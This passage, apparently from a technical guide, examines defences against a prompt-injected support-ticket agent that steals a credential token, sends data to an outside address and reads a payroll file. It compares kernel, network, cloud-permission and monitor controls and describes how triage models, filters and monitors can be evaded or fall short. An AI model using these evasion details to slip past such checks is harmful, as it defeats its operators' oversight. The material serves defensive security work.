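In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one review used about 6,000 tokens. Reviewing all 10 million daily events separately would take about 60 billion tokens, compared with about 6 million for the 1,009 alarms. Model triage is therefore practical only after methods that need less computation have discarded almost all events, and it can't detect an attack that those methods discarded.

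It is also slower than the attack. Elastic says its own security team cut alert triage from 30 minutes to under 3. If a three-minute review began when `cat` opened the token file, it would finish at 10:45, after the outside connection and the payroll read. A model can instead review an action before it happens, as in Zhang and colleagues' design, but the agent has to wait. Their study measured tokens but didn't measure the wait.

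A provider's safety filters may block the review. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the provider refused 15 of the tuned system's 347 requests, nearly all of them about unsafe runs. One refusal depended on the word "silently" in the agent's task. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as detections, and 14 of the system's 59 detections had no other basis. Without those 14, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6 per cent. Hugging Face had the same problem with hosted models when it investigated an intrusion into its own systems. If the provider refuses a review, the alert should stay open for a person to examine.

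An attacker's text can influence the reviewer as well as the agent. A triage model may have to read the malicious ticket to judge the ticket agent's behaviour, and the ticket could contain instructions for the triage model too. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the log, but an unaltered log can still contain malicious text. They leave tests against attackers who know about the monitor to future work.

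Operators can reduce this risk by giving the model less free text. King and colleagues' summaries of system calls contain mainly counts, network addresses and temporary file names. Given these summaries, general-purpose models with no special training on these sessions reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on unfamiliar attacks. An attacker can still choose a file name, but it holds much less text than a ticket. But the summaries also omit what the agent was supposed to be doing. Operators can also limit the effect of the model's verdict, for example by letting the model add an explanation to the credential-read alert or raise its priority, but not close it.

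## Blocking an action in the kernel, on the network and through cloud permissions

The attack on the ticket agent takes 51 seconds, so stopping it requires controls that act without waiting for an analyst. Operators can put these controls in the kernel of the pod's machine, on the network around the pod and in the cloud provider's permission system. Each can stop a different part of the attack.

### Refusing, killing and containing

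A control can refuse an action before it happens, kill the process that attempted it, or contain the damage afterwards.

| Step | Refusing the action | Killing the process | Containing the damage later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. `cat` opens the token file | `cat` gets an error, and the token never reaches the model | `cat` dies, probably before it can read the token | Responders cut off the token's access, if they are quick |
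| 4. `curl` sends data outside | No connection, so no data leaves | A long upload stops partway, but a short one may already be over | Further uploads fail, but the data already sent is gone |
| 5. `aws` reads the payroll file | AWS returns an error instead of the file | Later reads stop, but AWS may already have sent this file | Later reads with the same credentials fail |

Blocking step 3 does not prevent step 5. `aws` has to open the token file for its normal work, so a rule that blocks only `cat` still lets the agent call the storage API. To protect the payroll file, the company would also have to block the request in its cloud permissions.

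Sysdig's tool for AI agents can also pause an action until a person approves it, according to Help Net Security. Sysdig says the tool blocks forbidden actions before they run and kills the process if one runs anyway.

### Seccomp filters

Seccomp lets Linux programs restrict their own system calls with old-style BPF filters. The harness can install a filter on itself, or the container system can install one before it starts the harness. The kernel then runs the filter at every system call. The filter can allow the call, log it, return an error without running it, kill the process, or hand the decision to another process. If several filters apply, the kernel follows the strictest verdict. Child processes inherit the filters, so they also apply to any script the agent starts.

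According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter receives the system call's number and argument values but can't follow pointers into the program's memory. `openat` takes the file name as a pointer, so the filter gets a memory address instead of the path and can't tell the token file from a ticket attachment. `connect` also takes the destination's network address as a pointer, so the filter can't read that either. A filter can refuse all new internet sockets, because the socket type is a plain number, but that also prevents the process from reaching the model service.

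According to the kernel's documentation, seccomp can inspect system call arguments, although Ghimire and colleagues write that it doesn't. They are right that it can't distinguish a read of the password file from a read of a temporary file, because the file's path is passed as a pointer, which seccomp can't follow.

The documentation also warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much kernel code a program can reach, which helps if an agent tries to exploit a flaw in that code. Steps 3 to 5 don't depend on a kernel flaw, and they use system calls that almost every program makes.

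### Refusing at a security hook

Since Linux 5.7, eBPF programs can take part in the kernel's own access checks. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of a process that requests a socket. If the eBPF program at that hook returns zero, the process gets its socket, and if it returns an error, the kernel denies the request. For the token file, the sequence might be:

1. `cat` calls `openat` with the path of the token file.
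2. The kernel copies the path into its own memory and finds the file.
3. Before it completes the call, the kernel runs the eBPF program at the file-opening hook.
4. The program finds the process in a map of the agent's process tree and the file in a map of protected files.
5. It returns `-EPERM`, the code for "operation not permitted".
6. `cat` prints an error message and exits, and the harness passes the message to the model.

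Aqua Security's *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions* explains that a program can still change a call's arguments until the kernel has finalized them, so a blocking rule belongs at a hook like this one, which runs after that point.

The rule in step 4 would also block the harness, which is in the same process tree and needs the token. The eBPF program must therefore also check the running program's name or file, as the detection rule for `cat` did.

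Return values have different meanings in a program attached to a single cgroup, where zero refuses the action and one allows it. A developer who wants to apply a machine-wide rule only to the ticket agent's cgroup therefore can't reuse the program unchanged.

Blocking an action may not delay an agent for long if the model treats the block as a technical fault. Sysdig's researchers describe a ransomware campaign in which an attacking AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own login failure in 31 seconds.

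### Overriding a result and killing a process

Tetragon's *Enforcement* describes two ways for an eBPF program to act at other hooks. The first is to override a function's return value. The kernel skips the function and returns a value set in the policy, usually an error, which looks to the monitored program like an ordinary refusal. Overriding generally works only for system calls and security checks, because few other kernel functions allow it.

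The second way is to send the process a `SIGKILL`, a signal that it can't ignore. This always ends the process, but it may not stop the action. If the policy kills a process in the middle of a `write`, the data may still reach the file. Tetragon recommends combining the signal with an override if the action must not complete.

The kernel can't kill a process halfway through a system call, since the process may hold locks that other processes are waiting for. Instead, it marks the process for termination and kills it just before it would return to the program's own code. By then the system call has often taken effect. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert tested killing processes as a way to block their actions at Elastic, which wanted a fallback for machines where eBPF programs couldn't use security hooks. The process died every time, but many file operations still took effect, and for some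 of them the outcome depended on the file system. Haesbaert concludes that killing can be reliable in some cases, but only for someone who knows the environment very well.

For the ticket agent, a kill is therefore better at protecting secrets than at preventing damage. The kill ends `cat` before it returns from `openat`, so `cat` never reads the token. But if the agent mistakes a folder of attachments for temporary files, each kill may stop the deleting program only after it has deleted a file.

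### Vigil and eBPF-PATROL

Vigil is an open-source tool from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. It has a separate policy, called a profile, for each kind of agent. The institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* shows a profile that lists forbidden paths, permitted networks and permitted programs, and names the process at the root of the agent's process tree. The supplied profiles for Claude Code and Gemini's command-line agent allow actions by default, while the one for Ollama, a program that runs models locally, blocks them by default.

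Vigil's eBPF programs sit at the security hooks for opening files, connecting and running programs. Each looks up the path or IPv4 address in a map and returns `-EPERM` if it finds a match. A process outside the kernel fills these maps. According to Vector Institute's *vigil*, this process also compares incoming events with the profile and writes further block decisions to a map. If the token file is in the map when the agent starts, the kernel refuses the first attempt to open it. If the process adds an address only after seeing a suspicious connection, it can block only later connections.

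Vigil observes only the agent's process tree, but Vector Institute doesn't say whether its refusals are also limited to that tree. An operator should test this before putting a widely used file on the list. Under the installation instructions, the operator starts Linux with a setting that names eBPF as the only security module. Linux then leaves out any module the setting doesn't name, so a company that relies on AppArmor, a common Linux security module, has to add it to the setting. Vector Institute has published no test results for Vigil.

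eBPF-PATROL, the rule-based tool from November 2025, puts the decision outside the kernel altogether. Its policies name a system call, conditions on its arguments and an action, which can be to deny the call, kill the process or raise an alert. An eBPF program copies each event to a buffer, an ordinary process compares it with the policies, and the verdict goes back to the kernel through a map. Ghimire and colleagues measured an average of 23 microseconds between catching a call and deciding on it, and 41 microseconds at the 99th percentile. They report that the tool blocked all four kinds of attack in their test.

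Ghimire and colleagues don't explain how the tool can refuse the system call that triggered the policy check. They write that the process evaluates the policies asynchronously so as not to hold up the kernel. If the kernel doesn't wait, the call may well finish within those 23 microseconds, and the verdict can then only affect what the calling process does next. Until someone explains this, it's safer to assume that the tool reacts soon after a call than that it blocks the call.

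### ContractWarden: a contract before the task starts

In September 2026 the group behind Agent-Warden presented a system that turns labels into refusals. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, have a person decide in advance what a task may do with each valuable file or directory. The resulting contract gives every item on the operator's list one of three values:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
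- `deny` refuses attempts to open, create, shorten, rename or delete the file.
- `no_egress` lets the task use the file locally, but a process that has read it loses its network access.

A language model may suggest the values, but a person has to confirm each one. ContractWarden then holds the task's first process before it runs any code, loads the contract into eBPF maps, attaches the task's identity to the process and reads it back as a check. The process stays blocked until every step succeeds.

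The value `no_egress` depends on tracking who has received data from whom. Every process, and every file or channel that ContractWarden supports, has a state

S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩

L(x) is a row of 64 bits that records which tasks have influenced x, and E(x) is 1 if x has lost its network access. When data can pass from x to y, the new state of y is

⟨L(x) ∨ L(y), E(x) ∨ E(y)⟩

where ∨ means that a bit is 1 if it was 1 on either side. A bit can therefore go from 0 to 1 but never back. Nothing the agent does can restore its network access, and neither does removing the rule from the contract.

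Suppose the company marks the token file `no_egress`. When `cat` opens it, E(`cat`) becomes 1. `cat` passes the text to the harness through a pipe, so E(harness) becomes 1 too. The harness may already have an open connection, so ContractWarden checks every attempt to send data as well as every new socket and connection. `curl` would inherit the restriction from the harness, and step 4 would fail.

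But the harness can no longer reach its model either, because ContractWarden can't make exceptions for particular destinations. The harness reads the token whenever it needs cloud credentials, so it would lose access to the model the first time it fetched a routine attachment, before the agent reached the malicious ticket. `deny` would also stop the harness from reading the token. Contracts like these suit files that an agent doesn't need to read or can process without a remote service, but not a secret that the harness has to use.

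Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They judged each run by the system call's result and its effect on files and connections. In one test, a process could send data over an open connection until it read a protected file. In another, a task lost its network access after reading a file that a different task had written. The target program didn't start under any of the six kinds of setup failure the researchers caused. A restricted child process doesn't restrict its parent merely by exiting, which avoids one source of false links in Agent-Warden.

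These results show that the code follows its design on the paths that Cui and colleagues built and chose to test. They derived the 19 properties from their own threat model and left trials with realistic agent workloads to future work. The contract protects only the files that someone listed, and if a person confirms the wrong value, the protection will be wrong too. ContractWarden slowed file-heavy test programs by 12 to 62 per cent, depending on the machine.

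### ClawLess: a formal policy without tests

ClawLess, from April 2026, starts from a bleaker assumption. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, suppose that agents can attack any security mechanism and that someone will eventually mislead them into doing it. Their policy assigns permissions to three scopes: a sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent itself, and the monitor that watches it. If P(e, s) is the set of permissions that scope s has on a file, process or connection e, then for every e

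P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

so a downloaded script can never do more than the agent that fetched it. One of the permissions, `Visible`, lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. This is what the ticket agent needs, since it has to use the token but has no reason to know its text. Some trusted component would then have to sign the requests for it, and Lu and colleagues don't describe one.

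The policy can also depend on time. If e_f is a sensitive file and e_s an outgoing connection, one rule is

Read ∈ P(e_f, Agent, t) ⇒ □¬(Write ∈ P(e_s, Agent))

The square means "at all later times", so an agent that has read the file is never allowed to write to the connection again. An agent with a remote model would have the same problem here as under `no_egress`.

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares each configuration with these rules. If a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script outside the sandbox, the solver reports a violation. Lu and colleagues call their policies formally verified in this sense. The solver can find a contradictory configuration, but it doesn't prove that the enforcement software has no bugs.

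To enforce its policies, ClawLess runs the agent on gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the agent's system calls itself, so few reach the machine's real kernel. eBPF programs check each call at its entry, before the kernel has finalized the arguments. An eBPF program at that hook can observe a call but can't block it through the program's return value, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how a failed check stops the call. They also report no tests, so ClawLess is so far a policy language with a plausible enforcement plan.

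### Landlock and virtual machines

Landlock, a security module that comes with Linux, lets a process restrict itself without special privileges. As Salaün (2026) describes in *Landlock*, the process lists the kinds of action to restrict, adds exceptions for the directories and network ports it still needs, and asks the kernel to apply the rules. The kernel then blocks all other actions of those kinds. Child processes created later inherit the restriction, and neither they nor the original process can lift it.

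The harness could keep its own access to the token file and apply Landlock to each shell command just before it runs, which would solve a problem that ContractWarden's contract can't. `cat` would get an error, while the harness could still fetch attachments. However, the harness's developers have to build this in, and it protects nothing if the harness itself goes wrong.

Landlock's network rules can limit which ports a program connects to, but not which addresses. Port 443 carries nearly all encrypted web traffic, so a command allowed to contact AWS on that port can also contact 203.0.113.20. Salaün also recommends that programs skip any restrictions an older kernel doesn't support and keep running. That makes sense for a program that has to run anywhere, but an operator should check which restrictions are in force.

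Virtual machines isolate an agent by giving it its own kernel. Lu and colleagues rate ordinary containers low on security and both gVisor and virtual machines high. They count one published vulnerability in gVisor and, over ten years, 37 in the container system Docker, five of them with a severity above 9 out of 10. Such counts also depend on how many people use and examine a product. AWS runs Lambda functions in small virtual machines, so Lu and colleagues are too sweeping when they call virtual machines impractical in the cloud because starting them takes high privileges.

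Isolating an agent in a virtual machine keeps it from breaking out to the host and to other customers' pods, but the agent can still use the token file, the open network and the cloud credentials because they are available inside the virtual machine. A sensor on the host can also no longer observe the agent's system calls, so the operator has to install one inside the virtual machine.

| Control | `cat` opens the token file | `curl` connects outside | Effect on normal work |
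|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil, token file and address on its lists | Refused | Refused | The harness can't read the token either |
| ContractWarden, `deny` | Refused | Allowed | The harness can't read the token either |
| ContractWarden, `no_egress` | Allowed | Refused | The harness loses its remote model |
| Landlock, applied to shell commands | Refused | Refused if the port is closed | Commands lose every service on that port |
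| Virtual machine | Allowed | Allowed | Little |

### Outbound network rules

An outbound rule limits where a pod may connect, whichever program makes the connection. The standard Kubernetes format for such rules is the network policy, which selects pods by their labels and lists the destinations and ports they may use. Once a policy for outgoing traffic applies to a pod, the pod can reach only the destinations listed in the policies that apply to it. Kubernetes only stores the policy, and a separate network plugin enforces it. If the cluster's plugin doesn't support network policies, they have no effect and the operator gets no error.

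The ticket agent needs to reach the cluster's name service, the ticketing system, the model service and AWS. If the list allows only those, `curl` can't reach 203.0.113.20 and step 4 fails. The plugin enforces the rule outside the pod, so a process inside the pod can't switch it off. According to Tigera, eBPF programs that watch this traffic can also show whether an agent is trying to bypass the company's gateway to its model.

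Standard network policies identify outside destinations by ranges of IP addresses, and many services share these ranges. A content delivery network may serve thousands of unrelated websites from one range. If the model service uses such a network, a rule that allows its addresses also allows the other sites. The addresses also change, so the operator has to keep the list up to date or allow a range wide enough for future changes.

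Cloud storage is the worst case for the ticket agent because all AWS customers in a region reach their buckets through the same pool of addresses. A rule that allows those addresses so the agent can fetch attachments from the company's bucket also lets it upload them to a bucket owned by another customer.

Some network plugins accept domain names instead. They read DNS replies and temporarily allow the addresses in them, but they still allow or block each connection by its address, which several domains may share. A proxy can be more precise because it handles the request itself. It can check the site's name and, if it decrypts the traffic, the content too. For storage, the AWS private endpoints mentioned earlier offer more exact control, because each endpoint can have a policy listing the buckets it will serve. If that policy lists only the company's bucket and the network rule blocks every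 other route to the storage service, the agent can't reach any other bucket.

### Limits in the cloud's permissions

Only the cloud provider can refuse step 5 with full knowledge of the request. AWS receives the caller's identity, the action and the object's name, and checks them before returning any data. The same check applies if someone steals the credentials and uses them from another machine.

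The main principle is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. In simplified form, the ticket agent's permissions could be:

```
allow  read  company-files/attachments/*
deny   read  company-files/finance/*
```

The first line is enough to prevent the payroll read, because AWS refuses any request that no rule allows. The second line is an explicit deny, which overrides every rule that allows the same action. The finance folder therefore stays closed even if an engineer later makes the mistake of giving the agent's role access to the whole bucket to fix a fault.

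A deny rule can also have conditions. The company could deny any request made with the agent's role that doesn't come through the company's own network, which would make credentials sent to an outside address much less useful there. It needs to test this rule first, because some AWS services make requests on a customer's behalf from outside that network.

Permissions specify which actions are allowed on which objects, regardless of purpose. The ticket agent has to read attachments, so the rules above would let it read every customer's attachments while it works on a single ticket. Using separate credentials for each tool call, as AWS recommends, could limit the agent to one ticket's folder, as long as the shell can't use broader credentials.

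Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them if the agent leaks them. They do little against the attack itself, which would take only a small fraction of even a 15-minute session.

### Revoking a session and isolating a pod

Temporary AWS credentials have an expiry time, and AWS provides no way to cancel a single set early. Responders revoke them by adding an explicit deny to the role for all sessions that began before a chosen time. If they choose 10:43, the ticket agent's session from 08:15:04 loses access, and so does every other pod that uses the role, until it gets new credentials. Giving each agent its own role limits this disruption.

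The compromised pod can also request new credentials after the cut-off, so responders have to stop it from getting them or remove the role's permissions until they have dealt with the pod.

Responders can isolate a pod by giving it a label that matches a network policy with no permitted destinations. The pod keeps running, so investigators can still examine its processes and memory. A destination stays open if any policy for the pod allows it, so the new label has to replace the one that gave the agent its normal access. Depending on the network plugin, existing connections may stay open after the change, and responders may have to kill the process that holds them.

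Deleting the pod is simpler, but it destroys evidence. Kubernetes may also start a replacement at once, and if the malicious ticket is still in the queue, the new agent will read it. Someone has to remove the ticket or pause the agent before deleting the pod.

### How fast each control acts

The controls that need no alert have a clear advantage in speed.

| Control | What sets it off | Delay after that |
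|---|---|---|
| Refusal by a seccomp filter or at a security hook | The system call | None, because the call waits for the verdict |
| Kill by an eBPF program | The system call | Until the call is about to return |
| Network rule or cloud permission already in place | The connection or request | None |
| Verdict from eBPF-PATROL | An event from its sensor | 23 microseconds on average |
| New network rule for a pod | An alert | No guaranteed maximum |
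| Revoking a role's sessions | An alert | No guaranteed maximum |
| Deleting a pod | An alert | Up to 30 seconds by default, while programs shut down |

Kubernetes sets no deadline for plugins to apply a new network policy. AWS copies permission changes to many machines and doesn't promise when the last one will be updated. Both kinds of change often take effect within seconds, but a company that depends on them should measure the delay in its own systems.

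The alert usually adds more delay than the control does. Suppose the sensor raises an alert one second after `cat` opens the token file, and a program automatically deletes the pod. The pod is gone by 10:42:38 at the latest, which is too late to prevent the outside connection at 10:42:31 but 20 seconds before the payroll read. If someone first spends three minutes on triage, the pod runs until about 10:45:38 and the agent completes all its steps.

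Starting from the cloud log is even slower, because the record of the payroll read doesn't arrive until around 10:48. A program could revoke the session then. A team that needs three minutes for triage could revoke it at around 10:51, eight minutes after AWS returned the file.

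## Rules that depend on the order of events and the flow of data

Most of the controls in the previous section check each action separately. For example, they check whether `cat` may open the token file or whether the pod may contact an address. The company might prefer a rule such as "data from the credential file must not reach the network". No single event breaks that rule, because `cat` may open the file if the contents stay on the machine, and `curl` may connect to an outside address if it sends something else.

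*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to a website, the second copies a confidential inventory over the report, and the third uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second, which it can do only if it has a record of the copy in between.

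Checking rules about order also requires a record of earlier events. If a project requires tests before every commit, a commit is allowed only if the tests have passed since the last edit.

### Labels as memory

Labels store the relevant information about past events, so a monitor doesn't have to search a log for it. AgentLoupe uses labels to help an analyst trace an event back to a prompt. ActPlane, the enforcement system from Zheng and colleagues, labels processes, files and network endpoints. It checks these labels before or just after an action and can stop the action.

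Suppose the operator declares the token file a source of the label SECRET and forbids connections by any process with that label. The agent copies the token into a new file and then uploads that file:

| Event | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|
| The harness starts `cp` (fork) | `cp` inherits the harness's labels, which don't include SECRET |
| `cp` reads the token file | `cp` gets SECRET |
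| `cp` writes `notes.txt` | `notes.txt` gets SECRET |
| The harness starts `curl` (fork) | `curl` inherits the harness's labels, still without SECRET |
| `curl` reads `notes.txt` | `curl` gets SECRET |
| `curl` tries to connect to 203.0.113.20 | The rule finds SECRET at a network target, and the kernel refuses the connection |

ActPlane combines labels as ContractWarden does, so spreading only adds labels. A label means that data from the source may have reached an object, so `notes.txt` would get SECRET even if `cp` had written unrelated data to it.

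The table assumes that the harness hasn't read the token yet. In practice, the harness reads it to fetch attachments, and every command it starts afterwards inherits the SECRET label. Unlike ContractWarden, ActPlane lets the operator exempt AWS and the model service by listing them as permitted targets. But once every command has the label, the rule does little more than an ordinary list of permitted addresses.

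### What projects ask of their agents

The instruction files that Zheng and colleagues collected from 64 projects show how common such rules are. Of 2,116 statements in the files, 1,361 require, forbid or restrict something an agent does, and the rest describe the project. About 17 per cent of these 1,361 rules concern only the agent's reasoning or style. The other 83 per cent are visible to the system in some form:

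| What a check has to examine | Share of the 1,361 rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one kind of variable declaration rather than another |
| One event | 29% | Don't push to the main branch |
| Several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

ActPlane handles only the last two groups, which contain 607 rules. A kernel monitor like it therefore covers a little under half of the rules, and the 83 per cent is an upper limit for system-level checks in general. Zheng and colleagues leave the checking of file contents to programmers' existing code-checking tools.

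A minority of rules cover several events, but 81 per cent of the projects have at least one such rule. Some require events to happen in a set order, and others require two files to change together, such as documentation and the code it describes.

Of the visible rules, 73.6 per cent don't spell out every command and path. The missing context is usually a fact about the project, but some rules depend on the current task, such as those that allow an action only with the user's approval. The rules about several events are the hardest to check and also the least specific, since 95 per cent of them need context. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the exact rules, because it has already read the project and the request.

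### A rule in ActPlane's language

The following rule, modelled on one that Zheng and colleagues took from a real project, requires tests before a commit:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-first:
    kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "src/**"
    because "Run pytest before committing."
```

The first line labels any process that runs `claude` AGENT, and its child processes inherit the label. The rule applies when a process with that label starts `git` with the argument `commit`, so it doesn't apply to a developer's own commits.

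The `unless` line makes the rule depend on earlier events. It lifts the rule if `pytest` has finished with exit code 0 (success) since the last change to a file under `src`. Without the `since` part, one successful run would permit every later commit in the session.

`kill` ends the process after the operation. Here the operation is the start of a program, so the kernel should end `git` before it commits anything. A rule can also use `block`, which prevents the operation, or `notify`, which lets it proceed and informs the agent. The harness passes the text of the `because` line to the model.

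In a test of whether agents can write such rules, a coding agent running GPT-5.5 translated all 607 into rules that compiled, for about three cents each. Two needed a second attempt. Two-thirds of the resulting clauses only notify the agent. A later test showed that a rule that compiles can still be too narrow or too broad.

### Adding rules without weakening others

An agent that writes its own rules could also write itself an exception. ActPlane prevents this with policy domains, each of which covers a process tree. A domain D has all the rules of the domain above it, plus its own:

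policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

The operator loads the first rules before the agent starts. The agent can then submit changes while it works, and a checker inside the kernel accepts them only if they add labels or rules, or narrow what a process may do. The checker rejects any change to an inherited rule. It also rejects any new label that would satisfy an inherited rule's exception, so the agent couldn't add a label that makes `test-first` treat the tests as passed. An agent could still confine a sub-agent to one directory without affecting other agents on the machine.

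If a prompt injection takes over the agent, the agent may write no useful rules, but the operator's rules still hold. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the agent's own rules as a help to a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. The company would have to write the rule that protects the ticket agent's token.

Long sessions can leave too many objects labelled. Zheng and colleagues mention a way to clear inherited labels but don't explain how it fits with their claim that labels are permanent. Anyone who relies on labels to protect secrets needs to know who can clear the labels.

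### The test on 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues sampled 38 rules and had an agent write five short work histories, or traces, for each. Two of the five complied with the rule and three broke it, for a total of 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. An agent under test replayed each trace and could then continue for up to five steps. A language model judged whether the agent had moved back towards following the rule, or whether the monitor had wrongly interfered.

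The comparison included three monitors that work on tool calls: a language model that approves each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which labels data inside the agent's tool-calling loop. It also included a version of ActPlane without its explanations.

| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly stopped, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
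| Text patterns | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A monitor that never intervened would get all 76 compliant traces right and score 40 per cent, only slightly less than the tool-level monitors. ActPlane scored higher mainly because it caught more violations inside scripts and other programs that tool calls start. In a repeat of the test with a different model for the agent and the judge, ActPlane scored 77.4 per cent.

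ActPlane wrongly stopped 18 traces, almost a quarter of the compliant ones. In 17 of those 18, the translated rule was too broad. The error rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the agent that wrote the traces deliberately made compliant ones resemble violations.

Zheng and colleagues also showed the translating agent the 28 violations that ActPlane had missed and let it revise its rules once. The revised rules caught 26 of them. But they reran only the missed violations, so they did not measure how many more compliant traces the revised rules would stop.

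### Why an explained refusal works better

The version of ActPlane that gave the agent explanations detected 88 violations, and the version that returned only an error detected 86. The agent moved towards compliance after 97.7 per cent of detections when it received an explanation, but after only 31.4 per cent when it did not.

A message such as "Run pytest before committing" identifies the rule and the missing step, which a bare error code does not, so the model can request that step in its next tool call. An explanation also helps with monitoring, because when an agent revises its plan, the monitor can check the second attempt.

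The scoring probably exaggerates the difference. Under the judge's instructions, a violation counts as resolved if the agent learns of it and may try to comply, even if it never finishes the task, which puts silent refusals at a disadvantage. Almost any visible warning on a compliant trace also counts as an error, which may be why the silent version wrongly stopped only one compliant trace. The effect of explanations on mistaken agents is still plausible and large. If an attacker controls the agent, the refusal itself must block the action, whatever text comes with it.

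The gains were smaller on complete coding tasks. On 21 tasks that Zheng and colleagues chose because they included enforceable instructions, ActPlane raised the score for fulfilling the user's request by 9.9 points and the compliance score by 2.8 points, compared with no enforcement.

### 361 unsafe office tasks

Another test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks that require an unsafe action, such as leaking credentials or falsifying financial records. Before each run, a separate agent read the task description and wrote a policy, which ActPlane loaded as the operator's policy. The policy-writing agent found something to forbid in 303 of the tasks.

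Without ActPlane, the tested agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane ended the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74 per cent). In the other 28, the harm was in a message or a file's content, or happened inside a service that ActPlane's hooks don't cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

These tasks suit the method because the policy writer can see the harmful request in the task description. The ticket agent's task, however, is only to summarise tickets. The harmful instructions arrive later, in a ticket, so the policy writer would have to anticipate the credential theft from a task that doesn't mention credentials.

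### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and can only halt it. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, the rule has to be a safety property. The actions in a single run must be enough to decide whether that run complies, and a compliant run must contain no earlier point at which it had already broken the rule. If P is the set of permitted runs, then every forbidden run σ has a finite beginning τ at which the violation is final:

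σ ∉ P ⇒ some finite beginning τ of σ has no continuation in P

The monitor halts the program just before it completes such a τ. The rule about tests and commits fits this pattern, because the violation is final once `git` commits untested code.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "Every ticket that the agent opens must eventually get a summary" by halting the agent. The summary may still come, however long the agent has taken, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it should act. Halting the agent would guarantee that the summary never comes. With a deadline, the monitor could detect a violation, but it couldn't prevent one because it can't write the summary itself.

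A monitor also can't check the rule "data from the credential file must not reach the network" if it is taken literally. A message contains information from the file if a different token in the file would have led to a different message. Checking this requires comparing runs, and the monitor sees only one. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own monitor. Label systems instead enforce a stricter rule, that no process that may have received data from the file may send anything. A monitor can check that rule at every event, but it will sometimes block harmless messages.

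### Kairos: deciding later

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor around the agent's virtual machine. File changes go to a temporary layer that only the agent sees, and web requests go through a proxy that can hold them.

For each action, the operator's policy gives one of three verdicts:

- It refuses the action if a rule forbids it.
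- It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as a command or a destination, come from a trusted source and the data may go there.
- It defers everything else, and the agent continues as if the action had succeeded.

An "oracle" releases or refuses a deferred action before it can take permanent effect. The oracle is a language model by default but can be a person. It judges the action in light of the user's task and the events so far, and it can't overturn a refusal by the policy.

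In Hempel and colleagues' example, a coding agent follows instructions in a web guide to install a script that runs at every commit. Such scripts are common, so Kairos defers the change. When the agent then commits, the script tries to send a private key to an outside server. The policy denies the request, and the oracle discards the script. A monitor that had to decide immediately would have had no evidence against the script.

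If the ticket agent uploads data to 203.0.113.20, Kairos can hold the upload because the address comes from an untrusted ticket. Meanwhile, `curl` gets a made-up reply. Kairos can't use a made-up reply for a download because the agent needs the real one, so the oracle has to decide before the request leaves.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 injection cases, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of harmless tasks, about as many as without protection. When Hempel and colleagues refused every action that Kairos would have deferred, security stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of harmless tasks. Most of the security therefore came from the policy, and deferral let the agent complete more harmless tasks.

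When an attacker rewrote the injections after each failure, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. In the successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle accepted the document's instructions as the user's. Under attack, the agent completed fewer open-ended tasks with Kairos (37.1 per cent) than without it (55.5 per cent), because later steps often depended on actions that Kairos had held.

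None of these tests used the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to the tool calls, which give a policy more information than raw file operations and web requests do. A real deployment could be less secure than the tested setup.

### Tether: what the proofs cover

Tether, a monitor from Sistla and colleagues, also holds effects back, but only for one command at a time. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds its web requests. It then translates the record into abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent; otherwise it discards them.

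Tether labels both files and the agent's working memory. Copying a secret file labels only the copy, while printing the file labels the memory, because the model will read the output. The policy in Sistla and colleagues' tests blocked the agent from printing a token file marked as secret, so step 3 would fail under it. The `aws` command also reads the token and then sends a request, so the operator would have to approve AWS as a destination.

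Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small checker can verify mathematical proofs. They proved seven statements about the policy, including that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start, and that secret data is never sent to an outside host. The proofs cover every starting state and every finite sequence of abstract actions. A language model wrote proofs, but the checker would reject an incorrect one.

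The proofs don't cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether misses a copy, its policy engine applies the rules correctly but to an incomplete record of the data flow. Sistla and colleagues looked for such errors with randomly generated file operations and with an agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts at first and in none after two rounds of repairs, though such tests can't rule out remaining errors.

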